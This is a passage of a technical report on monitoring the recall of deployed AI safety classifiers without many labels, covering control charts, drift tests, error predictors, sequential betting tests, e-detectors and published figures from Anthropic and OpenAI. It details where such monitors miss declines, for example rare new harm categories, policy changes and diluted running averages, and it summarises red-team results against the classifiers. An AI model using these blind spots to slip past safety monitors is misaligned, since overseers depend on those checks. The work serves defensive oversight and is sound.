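Ordinary changes in harmless traffic can cause false alarms. Leong calibrated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on prompts from one dataset, then ran DeBERTa on a mixture that also contained code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Every prompt was harmless, but the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limits on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

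It is unclear whether a CUSUM has the same problem. In one run of this experiment, its false-alarm rate rose to 100%, and in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why the runs differed.

A larger baseline also improved detection. When 30% of the prompts were paraphrases, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a baseline of 100 scores and in all 10 with a baseline of 500. An operator with plenty of unlabelled traffic can easily build a baseline of many thousands of scores, drawn from every product and day of the week.

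### Exchanges without a valid score

The share of exchanges that never get a valid score is one of the few label-free measurements with a clear meaning. When reasoning models returned empty replies in Leong's tests, the score defaulted to 1.0, the highest level of harm, which produced false flags. Software that defaulted to the lowest harm score would let the same exchanges through without any error message.

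The missing scores may also be concentrated among harmful exchanges. Leong measured how many tokens, including hidden reasoning, OpenAI's o3 needed to return a valid score. An allowance of 46 tokens was enough for half of the harmless prompts, but o3 needed 117 to score half of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer and ended in machine-generated text, so harmfulness may not explain the difference.

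Suppose the hypothetical service used such a model with an allowance of 100 tokens and treated an exchange as harmless whenever the model's reply was empty. At that allowance, o3 gave a valid score for 45% of harmful prompts. Leong's fitted curve implies that about one harmless prompt in 11,000 would get no score. The service would then have about 1,430 empty replies a day, 550 of them to harmful exchanges. Recall could be no higher than 45%, even though 99.99% of all checks would return a valid score.

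A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place would show 100%. A chart of the number of empty replies, which should normally be close to zero, would raise an alarm on the first day.

### Changes in the inputs

An operator can also monitor whether the exchanges themselves resemble those at launch. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. A model trained on chest X-rays still returns a diagnosis when given an image of a knee, so a hospital needs to notice when the wrong images arrive.

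Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features.
2. The software measures how similar these features are to the average features of the baseline images.
3. A control chart plots the similarity, either for each image or as a daily average.

In the simulations, a hospital processed 100 images a day for 60 days. In one task, the correct images were CT scans showing horizontal slices of the body, and the wrong ones were CT scans showing vertical slices. The share of wrong images was at most 1% in the first month and between 3% and 5% in the second. A CUSUM of the daily average gave an alarm two days after the change. A Shewhart chart gave a single alarm on day 37 and then returned to normal. In a task that mixed chest X-rays with other kinds of image, the CUSUM gave an alarm after one day, and the Shewhart chart of daily averages gave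 none.

When the new images were chest X-rays of children, the CUSUM again reacted quickly, but it had already given several false alarms. Zamzmi and colleagues attribute these partly to the wide age range, since a teenager's X-ray can look like an adult's.

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of similarity measure. On the CT scans, features from a network trained without labels separated correct from wrong images with 51% accuracy, no better than chance. Features from a network trained on labelled examples of both reached 91%, but an operator worried about unknown kinds of harm has no such examples. The X-ray results are more encouraging, because a network trained only to tell healthy from diseased lungs also produced useful features.

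An alarm on these charts shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model handles the new ones worse. The shares in the simulations are also large for a safety classifier. If 1,000 exchanges of a new harmful kind arrived each day in the hypothetical service, they would make up 0.01% of traffic and would hardly move the daily average. Judging each exchange separately does not solve this, because the best version for CT scans wrongly rejected 15% of the correct images. At that rate, the service would wrongly flag about 1.5 million exchanges a day.

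Input charts are therefore better suited to detecting large changes, such as a new product, a new language or a fault that truncates every text. These changes can also lower recall, and an alarm shows the team which part of the traffic to label.

### Accuracy estimates from confidence

Many classifiers return a probability of harm, and an operator can use it to estimate accuracy. The method requires calibrated probabilities, which means that 20% of the exchanges with a probability of 0.2 are really harmful, and likewise at every other level. If qᵢ is the probability for exchange i, then

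estimated catches = Σ qᵢ over flagged exchanges

estimated misses = Σ qᵢ over unflagged exchanges

Dividing the catches by the sum of both gives an estimate of recall that needs no new labels.

When harm is rare, tiny calibration errors can badly distort this estimate. The unflagged exchanges in the running example should have an average probability of 5 in a million. If the classifier's average is too high by only one in 100,000, the method overcounts misses by 100 a day and estimates recall at 86% instead of 95%. Checking such small probabilities would require labeling about a million randomly chosen exchanges.

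Drift can also make the estimate too optimistic by breaking the assumption of a stable calibration curve. Suppose users reword requests so that 50 more harmful exchanges a day score near zero, and recall falls to 90%. The estimated catches fall from 950 to 900, but the estimated misses stay at about 50, because the new misses add almost nothing to the sum. Estimated recall is then 94.7%.

Garg and colleagues proposed a variant in 2022 that does not need exact probabilities. It uses labelled launch data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of exchanges below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of current traffic below that threshold is the estimate of the current error rate. For the hypothetical service, this estimate would mostly track false flags, which make up 4,050 of its 4,100 daily errors.

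Sahoo and colleagues showed that a classifier's confidence can fall much less than its accuracy. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and tested it on comments that were half toxic and half harmless. At first, the classifier's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Adding random noise to the embeddings reduced accuracy to 51.7%, barely better than guessing, but reduced average confidence only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

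In their explanation, the classifier's confidence depends on how far a text's embedding lies from the decision boundary. Noise moves many embeddings to the wrong side but does not bring them closer to the boundary on average.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence will not reliably reveal such a failure. This is true if the operator reads confidence as an estimate of accuracy, because an average of 73% would be 21 points too high. On a control chart, however, the 0.12 fall in average confidence would cross the control limit at once. Confidence in a yes-or-no decision lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and an average over 100 comments has a standard error of at most 0.025. The fall is almost five times that. The chart would show that something had changed, but not how much accuracy the classifier had lost.

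The noise was also artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that real model updates may change embeddings differently. They describe the noise as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise gives each of 896 coordinates a standard deviation of 0.02, which adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length. The result therefore doesn't show that classifiers collapse after small updates.

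### Predicting the classifier's errors

An operator can train a second model to predict where the classifier goes wrong, instead of relying on the classifier's own confidence. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a test based on this idea. "Harmful" in the title means changes that increase a model's errors.

They first train an error predictor on labelled data. A weak predictor can be enough, since it only has to rank likely errors above unlikely ones. They then use more labelled data to choose a cut-off above which the predictor marks an exchange as a likely error. The cut-off must keep wrong marks to at most 20% of all marks while finding as many real errors as possible. After launch, the test gives an alarm when

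S − F₀ − w > H₀ + tolerance

where S is the share of all exchanges since monitoring began that the predictor has marked. F₀ and H₀ are the shares that it marked wrongly and rightly in the labelled data, and w allows for sampling error. The test is anytime-valid, which means that its false-alarm bound holds however often the operator checks the result.

F₀ + H₀ is the share of marked exchanges in the labelled data, so the test checks whether the predictor now marks more exchanges than before. Drawing a conclusion about real errors from this requires assuming that the share of wrongly marked exchanges does not rise above F₀. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption on their datasets, where they had the true labels. It held in about half of the cases, and in the other half the excess was often below 0.01.

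An excess of 0.01 was small for those datasets. In the hypothetical service, it would mean 100,000 wrongly marked exchanges a day, about 24 times the classifier's total errors and 2,000 times its misses.

In thousands of simulated changes to four datasets, the test detected 83% of those that increased errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averages the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results came from predictors that explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors.

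Real differences between populations were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues used 2014 census data to train a model for each US state that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to the other states and to later years. The test detected 48% of the changes that increased errors, on average about 430 people after the change, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Because it missed about half of the harmful changes, a long period without an alarm is weak evidence that a model is still accurate.

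The kind of change matters too. One experiment used an image model known to perform poorly on blond men, and simulated drift by showing it more pictures of them. This resembles the earlier example of a shift towards other languages. A new kind of harm is different because the error predictor has no labelled examples of the classifier failing on it.

The test also understates a slow decline because it uses the average since monitoring began, which shows only about half of a steady rise. A policy change leaves every text, score and predicted error the same, so no label-free chart can detect the new misses it causes.

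Sandoval and Topcu applied error prediction to safety classifiers, using one probe on the classifier's activations for flagged exchanges and another for unflagged ones. A language model labelled the training data by applying a written policy. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes detected between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. Probes given only the classifier's score detected fewer in every case, because the classifier had confidently scored many of the missed items as harmless.

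To test the probes as a drift alarm, the researchers gradually added a new category of harm to the traffic of Llama Guard 3, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The probes raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5% and about 420 exchanges of the new kind had arrived. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, slightly later, at a typical share of 13.4%. It gave no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the probes gave 14. Both methods needed a share more than 1,000 times the prevalence in the running example.

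In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu added one category after another and updated the reference after each alarm. Two categories that came late in their sequences, fraud and material harm, never set off an alarm. The procedure collected labels only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether the classifier had handled these categories well. An operator who uses label-free alarms to save on labelling therefore still needs some labels at fixed intervals.

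### Disagreement between classifiers

Two classifiers that agreed at launch may react differently to unfamiliar inputs, so an increase in disagreement can be a sign of drift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, compare a model with variations of itself. They train its last layer to represent a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. The software draws many versions of the model from this range, measures how often each disagrees with the model's normal prediction, and records the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this on many samples of launch data shows which rates are normal. A new batch sets off an alarm if its rate is higher than, for example, 90% or 95% of the launch rates.

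The method is meant to ignore changes that do not reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on hospital records with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on later data in half-year batches. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and the method gave few false alarms compared with tests that respond to any change in the inputs. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then added older patients. Accuracy clearly fell, and the method detected the drop.

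Small batches gave erratic results. On heart-disease records from other hospitals, the method detected the loss of accuracy 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The last figure varied by 33 percentage points between repetitions. A batch of 50 exchanges from the hypothetical service would almost never contain a harmful one, so disagreement on that batch would reflect only how the classifier handles harmless traffic. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data change.

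Disagreement between models can rise without any loss of accuracy. Amoukou and colleagues describe a classifier that is always right, even after the inputs move to a new region. Other models can fit the launch data equally well but give different answers in the new region, because no launch data constrain them there. The researchers compared their test, which uses an error predictor, with Detectron, an older method that trains a new model to disagree with the original one on each batch. On the largest batches of health-survey data, Detectron found 98% of the harmful changes, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor found 74%, with 4% false alarms.

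Agreement between two classifiers does not show that they are accurate. Leong compared the scores of two OpenAI models on 30 ordinary harmful prompts and found a notable disagreement on only one, because both models recognised the prompts as harmful. Two classifiers that both missed a new kind of harm would agree just as closely.

Suppose the operator in the running example adds a second classifier with the same error rates, and that the two err independently. At launch, the second classifier flags about 4,100 exchanges a day that the first does not. Around 48 of these are harmful, and the rest are false flags. After the first classifier has declined slowly for five months, the number of harmful exchanges among them has risen to 95. The total has grown by about 48, which is less than its random variation of 64, so a chart of these disagreements would not reveal the decline.

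These disagreements are worth labeling, however. If reviewers read 2,000 of them a week, they would find about 23 real misses a week at launch and 46 after five months, with chance variation of 5 to 7. The same number of labels yielded 1.6 misses a week in the highest-scoring band of unflagged exchanges.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. If the second classifier caught only one in five of the first one's misses, reviewers would find about five a week, still three times as many as in the band. The comparison with the band also favours the second classifier, because both figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss. Harmful exchanges that both classifiers miss never appear among the disagreements, so part of the audit sample has to come from traffic that neither flags.

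## Sequential tests that combine few human labels with many machine labels

A team needs labels to tell whether the miss rate has risen. Human labels arrive a few at a time, and the team naturally checks the result whenever new ones come in. Ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals are not designed for repeated checks. Newer sequential tests are, and some also use machine labels to reach a conclusion sooner.

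### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs it on each week's new batch of test items, the chance of at least one false alarm within t weeks is

1 − 0.95ᵗ

which is 40% after ten weeks and 92% after 50. Pooling all results so far makes successive tests overlap, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard 90% confidence bound. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time at any single sample size, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

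*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) introduced the software library GLIDE. In its worked example, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, an assistant hallucinates in 28% of conversations for 50 weeks, and the team wants an alarm if the rate passes 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. The repeated significance test gave false alarms in 75% of Li's unchanged runs for the same reason. In 16 of the 60 runs where the judge did change, the first alarm came before the change.

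The operator could split the 5% among all future checks, for example by giving the kth check a share proportional to 1/k². The shares add up to no more than 5% however long monitoring lasts, but the check in week 50 is allowed a false-alarm probability of only about 1 in 80,000. Splitting the 5% this way wastes evidence because it ignores the overlap between checks. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, such corrections gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

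### Betting against the launch miss rate

That method treats monitoring as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the miss rate is above 5%. After each harmful test item, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1.05, a miss doubles the money and a catch reduces it by about 5%. At a true miss rate of 5%, these gains and losses cancel on average, so the bettor cannot expect a profit. At 10%, the money tends to grow.

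GLIDE's *Monitors* uses a theorem called Ville's inequality to explain why this controls false alarms. A bettor who cannot expect a profit has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ units. If the alarm is set at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every item for years. The bettor may change λ between bets, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

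Running such a bet against every possible miss rate gives a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval updated with each new result. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true miss rate, not just the one at a sample size chosen in advance.

The logarithms of the two multipliers are +0.693 and −0.054, the same scores as in the CUSUM for a doubling of the miss rate. But the CUSUM restarts at zero whenever it goes negative, whereas the bettor has to win back earlier losses.

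### Average run length or lifetime error

A control chart will eventually give a false alarm, and its designer can choose only the average time between false alarms. The CUSUM that averages 85 weeks between them has roughly a 46% chance of giving one within a year and a 95% chance within five years. An anytime-valid test can instead limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%.

The lifetime guarantee suits decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as withdrawing a version. For routine monitoring, occasional false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for faster detection. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that under a lifetime guarantee, the detection delay depends on when the change happens and typically grows with the logarithm of that time.

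A rule can also have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) constructs an extreme case, in which the rule raises an alarm immediately with, say, 99% probability and otherwise runs a detector with 100 times the planned average run length. The overall average is as long as planned, but almost every user gets an immediate false alarm.

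### Comparing the running error with the launch error

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test does not assume that the operator knows the launch error rate. It has four steps:

1. From labelled launch data, calculate an upper bound U on the launch error rate that is wrong with probability at most δ₁.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase that needs no action.
3. After each new label, update a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. The chance that this bound is ever wrong is at most δ₂.
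4. Give an alarm when L > U + ε.

If both bounds are right and the true increase is within the tolerance, L cannot exceed U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has probability at most δ₁ + δ₂. The error can be any loss with a known range, and the traffic may keep changing in any way, provided the observations are independent. The operator can also set a relative tolerance, such as a 20% increase, or replace U + ε with a fixed limit.

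The test ignores changes in the data that do not raise the error rate. Cao shows why this matters with a model that predicts income from census data. The inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in DC, compared with 17.1% in California. An alarm based on the size of the input shift would treat DC and South Dakota alike.

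In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits. Only moving the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried conformal test martingales, an older kind of betting test that detects any departure from a constant distribution. These tests reacted similarly to slow drifts whether they were harmful or harmless. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because they had no earlier data to compare it with.

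Uncertainty about the launch rate makes the test slow when errors are rare. If the safety classifier misses 50 of 1,000 launch items, an exact 97.5% upper bound on its miss rate is 6.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that ignores the low variance of such data, gives 9.3%. With the exact bound and a one-point tolerance, the lower bound on the running miss rate has to pass 7.5%. If the true rate were 10% from the first week, the test would take about 20 weeks to detect the change at 100 items a week, compared with two weeks for the CUSUM. The CUSUM is faster partly because it assumes a launch rate of exactly 5% and has no tolerance.

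### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add machine labels to this test. A labelling model labels a lot of traffic, people label a small random part, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the machine's bias. At each step, the estimated error rate is

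η × (machine-judged error on the traffic without human labels) + (human-judged error − η × machine-judged error, both on the human-labelled items)

Suppose η is 1 and the labelling model marks 12% of the classifier's decisions in the large sample as wrong. On the items that people also labelled, the model marks 11% as wrong and people mark 9%. The estimated error rate is 12 + 9 − 11 = 10%.

The two machine terms cancel on average for any η, so the estimate is unbiased even if the machine labels are poor. This requires only that the human-labelled items be a random sample of the same traffic and that the human labels be correct. The estimate also remains unbiased if a vendor changes the labelling model, because the correction always uses current machine labels.

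The weight η affects only the precision. The best value is

η = Cov(human-judged error, machine-judged error) / [(1 + n/N) Var(machine-judged error)]

where n and N are the numbers of items with and without human labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps. Because η never depends on the current step's data, the false-alarm guarantee is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

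The main experiment monitored a small language model answering questions from public benchmarks. Each step provided one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers switched to questions that another model had answered wrongly. The true average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The test with machine labels gave an alarm at about step 500, and the test with human labels alone at about step 530. Machine labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, or by about 12%. This saved about 30 human labels but required thousands of machine labels.

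With a better labelling model, the alarm came earlier on average. The table gives the average step at which the alarm occurred for each labelling model, with η either fixed at 1 or adapted to past data.

| Labelling model | Fixed η | Adaptive η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

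With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, the detection delay was about a third shorter than with human labels alone. In an image task where the error passed the limit at step 600, the alarm came at about step 760 with human and machine labels combined, and at about step 800 with human labels alone. A test with no human labels gave no alarm. When the labelling model was inaccurate, the adaptive version did about as well as human labels alone, but a fixed weight could make the test slower.

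These delays come with a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and the running bound accounts for 20 percentage points of that (δ₂ = 0.20). In Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for a fault present from the start, the delay is proportional to log(1/δ₂), so reducing δ₂ to 0.04 would double the delay.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* simulates 250 streams of 100 batches, each with 160 machine labels and 40 human labels. The false-alarm rate for weekly confidence intervals exceeded the 20% limit before the streams ended, while the rate for both anytime-valid tests stayed near zero. Machine labels again made detection faster and more reliable. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction (2025)* reports faster detection for a forest-cover classifier whose true labels arrive only occasionally.

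### Two practical costs of machine labels

The corrected estimate can lie between −η and 1 + η, whereas a plain error rate lies between 0 and 1. A wider range widens the confidence bound, so machine labels help only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

The range matters even more when the software treats each weekly average as one observation, as the bound in GLIDE's *Monitors* does. Suppose the limit is 6%, the false-alarm probability is 5% and the miss rate is 10% from the first week. With weekly averages of 100 human-labelled items, that bound would take more than two years to pass the limit, because it allows for weekly averages anywhere between 0 and 100%. Processing the same items one at a time would shorten the delay to about 650 items, or less than seven weeks. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only one human label per step.

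### Which errors to count when harm is rare

Both tests can monitor any bounded loss, but the overall error rate is a dangerous choice for a safety classifier because almost all of the classifier's errors are false flags. If the classifier in the running example stopped flagging anything, its errors would fall from 4,100 to 1,000 a day, and either test would register this complete failure as an improvement.

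Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest a loss that weights errors differently for each class, so that a miss could count 1,000 times as much as a false flag. The failure would then raise the loss, but harmful exchanges would still be as scarce in a random sample. It is better to test the miss rate, which is calculated only from harmful exchanges, and to test the false-positive rate separately. The false-positive test needs a relative tolerance, because an increase of one percentage point would make that rate about 26 times as high as at launch.

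Machine labels are useful only for live traffic, since the labels of seeded test items are already known. Suppose the high-score band contains 350,000 exchanges a week, of which 280 are misses, and a model judge labels every exchange. It recognises 90% of the misses and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless exchanges as misses. The table shows the standard error of the estimated weekly number of misses when people also label a random sample of 2,000 of the exchanges.

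| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 221 |
| Machine labels with η = 1 | 257 |
| Machine labels with the best weight, η = 0.42 | 175 |

Using the best weight improves the estimate as much as adding about 60% more human labels would, but the estimate is still poor. Checking every apparent miss, as described earlier, is still a better use of reviewers' time, because there are only about 600 such misses a week.

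The classifier's own scores are a worse source of machine labels. In Zhang and colleagues' image task, using a model's own confidence values triggered the alarm only slightly earlier, at about step 760 instead of 790. They would probably help less for a safety classifier, because Sandoval and Topcu found confident "safe" scores on missed items.

### How a long stable history delays the alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and its machine-label version both monitor the average error since monitoring began, and a long stable period dilutes any recent increase. Suppose the miss rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 10%. After k more weeks, the running average is

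(50 × 5% + k × 10%) / (50 + k)

It passes 6% only in week 13 after the jump, even with unlimited labels. By then the service has missed about 4,500 more harmful exchanges than usual. After 100 stable weeks, the wait would be 25 weeks. In general, after n stable weeks and a jump of Δ, the average exceeds a tolerance of ε once

k > nε/(Δ − ε)

Uncertainty adds much more delay. With 1,000 launch items, 100 new items a week and a 5% false-alarm probability, the test would take about two years to detect the jump.

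The running average dilutes the slow decline further because the miss rate rises so little in the early weeks. If recall starts to fall at launch, the average miss rate passes 6% after about nine weeks, when the current rate is 7%. If the same decline starts after 50 stable weeks and continues beyond five months, the average passes 6% only about 26 weeks into the decline, when the current rate is 10.9%.

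GLIDE's example has the same problem. In its second simulation, the hallucination rate stays at 28% for 15 weeks, then rises steadily to 63% over the next 30 weeks. The weekly rate passes the 30% limit in week 18, and the running average passes it in week 25. The anytime-valid alarm comes in week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%. The alarm is reliable, but it comes too late for an operator who wanted to act soon after the rate passed 30%.

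A betting test has this problem in another form. With the fixed bet described above, the bettor loses so much money over 50 stable weeks that they then need 42 weeks at a miss rate of 10% to reach 20 units. Smaller or adaptive bets would lose less.

### Windows and restarts

The simplest remedy is to average only recent results. With a ten-week window and unlimited labels, the average passes 6% in the third week after a jump to 10% and in the tenth week of a slow decline. GLIDE recommends this for detecting recent drift. But each new window is another chance for a false alarm, and the original guarantee does not cover an endless series of windows.

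Restarting the test every quarter also limits dilution. If each quarter's test has a 5% false-alarm probability, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 quarters, or five years. Each restart should keep the launch baseline, but it still discards evidence of a decline that began shortly before the restart.

Starting a new test at every observation avoids these gaps. The lifetime guarantee then becomes a guarantee on the average run length, which is at least 1/δ observations, as in Lorden's analysis of the CUSUM.

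An operator can keep the lifetime guarantee by starting later tests with less money. Shin and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the starting amounts of all the tests add up to at most 1. For example, the operator could start a new betting test each week, with 1/(w(w + 1)) units in week w, and raise an alarm when the tests together hold 20 units. After 50 stable weeks, the newest test starts with about 0.0004 units and has to grow about 53,000-fold to reach 20. At a miss rate of 10%, this takes roughly 530 items, or a little over five weeks. After ten stable years, it would take between seven and eight weeks.

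### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues' e-detectors combine tests started at different times into one nonnegative statistic, M. While nothing has changed, the average value of M at any stopping time is at most the average number of observations up to that time. If the operator stops when M reaches 8,500, the average run length without a change is therefore at least 8,500 observations.

Let Gₜ be the multiplier from the latest bet, here 2 for a miss and 0.947 for a catch. Starting from M₀ = 0, the two main versions are

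CUSUM version: Mₜ = Gₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts version: Mₜ = Gₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

The first keeps only the result from the most successful starting time. The second adds up the results from all starting times, as if the bettor received one new unit before every item. At the same limit, the second never raises an alarm later than the first, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when the operator cannot calculate a more exact limit for the first.

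With a limit of 8,500, the CUSUM version of the e-detector takes about 390 items to detect a doubling of the miss rate, and the Shiryaev–Roberts version takes about 220. The ordinary CUSUM takes 194 items with nearly the same average run length, but its limit is calculated by assuming that items are independent. The e-detector's guarantee holds as long as the chance of a miss, given all earlier results, never exceeds 5%, even if items are not independent.

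A launch rate above 5% would break that condition. The operator can allow for this by betting against the upper bound of 6.5% instead. The Shiryaev–Roberts version then takes about 430 items to detect a rate of 10%.

The next table compares the methods when the miss rate jumps from 5% to 10% after 50 stable weeks. The operator tests 100 items a week, and every method except the last treats the launch rate as exactly 5%.

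| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CUSUM | One per 85 weeks on average, if items are independent | 2 weeks |
| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector | At most one per 85 weeks on average | 2 weeks |
| Weekly betting tests with shrinking starting amounts | At most a 5% chance ever | 5 weeks |
| One betting test with a fixed bet | At most a 5% chance ever | 42 weeks |
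| Running average, with a one-point tolerance and 1,000 launch items | At most a 5% chance ever | 2 years |

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator can average three designed for miss rates of 7%, 10% and 20% without recalculating the limit. If only one of the three grows, it has to reach three times the limit to raise an alarm, which delays detection of a doubled miss rate by about 50 items.

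Shin and colleagues tested the e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The e-detector detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

E-detectors also rule out the trick in Cao's example. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t divided by the limit. For the safety classifier, this bound is 12% over the first ten weeks. If the team counts only the items it labels, a week without labels does not raise the bound.

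Li's experiments show that betting tests can detect changes quickly when there is little stable history. Li compared a betting test with a Page-Hinkley test whose threshold Li had set on 60 separate unchanged streams. The judge changed after only about 60 of the fixed human-labelled items. When the new version scored slightly more generously, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page-Hinkley test.

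### When to collect the labels

No test can detect a change before the next label arrives. Cao shows that, under a tight labelling budget, the worst-case delay is the sum of the time needed to collect enough evidence and the wait for the first label after the change. If the team runs all 100 test items every Monday morning, a fault that starts that afternoon goes unmeasured until the following Monday. Spreading the items over the week shortens this wait without adding any.

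Cao also proposes using unlabelled inputs to decide when to label more. A shift in the inputs starts intensive labelling, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. In the experiments, this kept the detection delay almost constant as the labelling budget shrank, while the delay grew for methods that used only past labels. A harmless shift could still make the system request almost every label, so an operator needs to cap the extra labels. The operator also needs to maintain the regular labelling that any label-free trigger requires.

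## What companies and public bodies report about monitoring

No company or regulator appears to have published a control chart of a safety classifier's recall, or even recall estimates for one classifier at different dates. Companies mostly publish flag rates, pre-release test results, and counts of enforcement actions. Anthropic gives the most detail, and has disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on some of its platforms for eleven months.

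### Flag rates

Anthropic's classifiers block exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the latest version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and that the first version had a refusal rate of 0.38%. They measured the 0.05% in shadow deployment, where a classifier scores live traffic without affecting the answers. In the running example, 0.05% corresponds to the 5,000 flags a day at launch, and 0.38% would be 38,000.

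Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries during one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. That would make it a false-positive rate, which is lower than the flag rate whenever some flags are correct. Telling the two rates apart requires labeling the flagged exchanges.

Neither rate shows recall, and the two published figures don't form a time series because they belong to different classifiers. A month of shadow deployment is long enough to start a daily chart of flags, but setting the chart's control limits requires the daily counts, not just their average.

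For two of the systems they tested, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Because the collection never changes, running the classifier on it again after an update shows whether it now flags more or fewer of the same texts. Like any fixed set of mostly harmless test items, WildChat can't be used to detect changes in traffic.

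### Tests before a release

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives figures closer to recall. Before deployment, the classifiers blocked 64.6% of the prompts or answers in one outside test of hazardous knowledge and 72.3% in another. Anthropic did not expect 100%, because both tests leave out the most dangerous questions. The classifiers also blocked everything in an internal trial about planning an attack, and 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions.

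The last figure is less precise than the size of the set suggests, because it corresponds to about 30 misses, all of which could come from variants of a single question.

Each of these figures describes one version on one occasion. Running the same sets through the live system every week would produce a chart of fixed seeded items. OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, include "production benchmarks" that could serve a similar purpose. These benchmarks consist of difficult conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent average traffic. An operator can use such a set to compare versions, but cannot estimate how much harm gets through by multiplying the set's error rate by the volume of traffic.

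Anthropic also pays outsiders to attack its classifiers and counts the high-risk vulnerabilities they find. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Per thousand queries |
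|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final version with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

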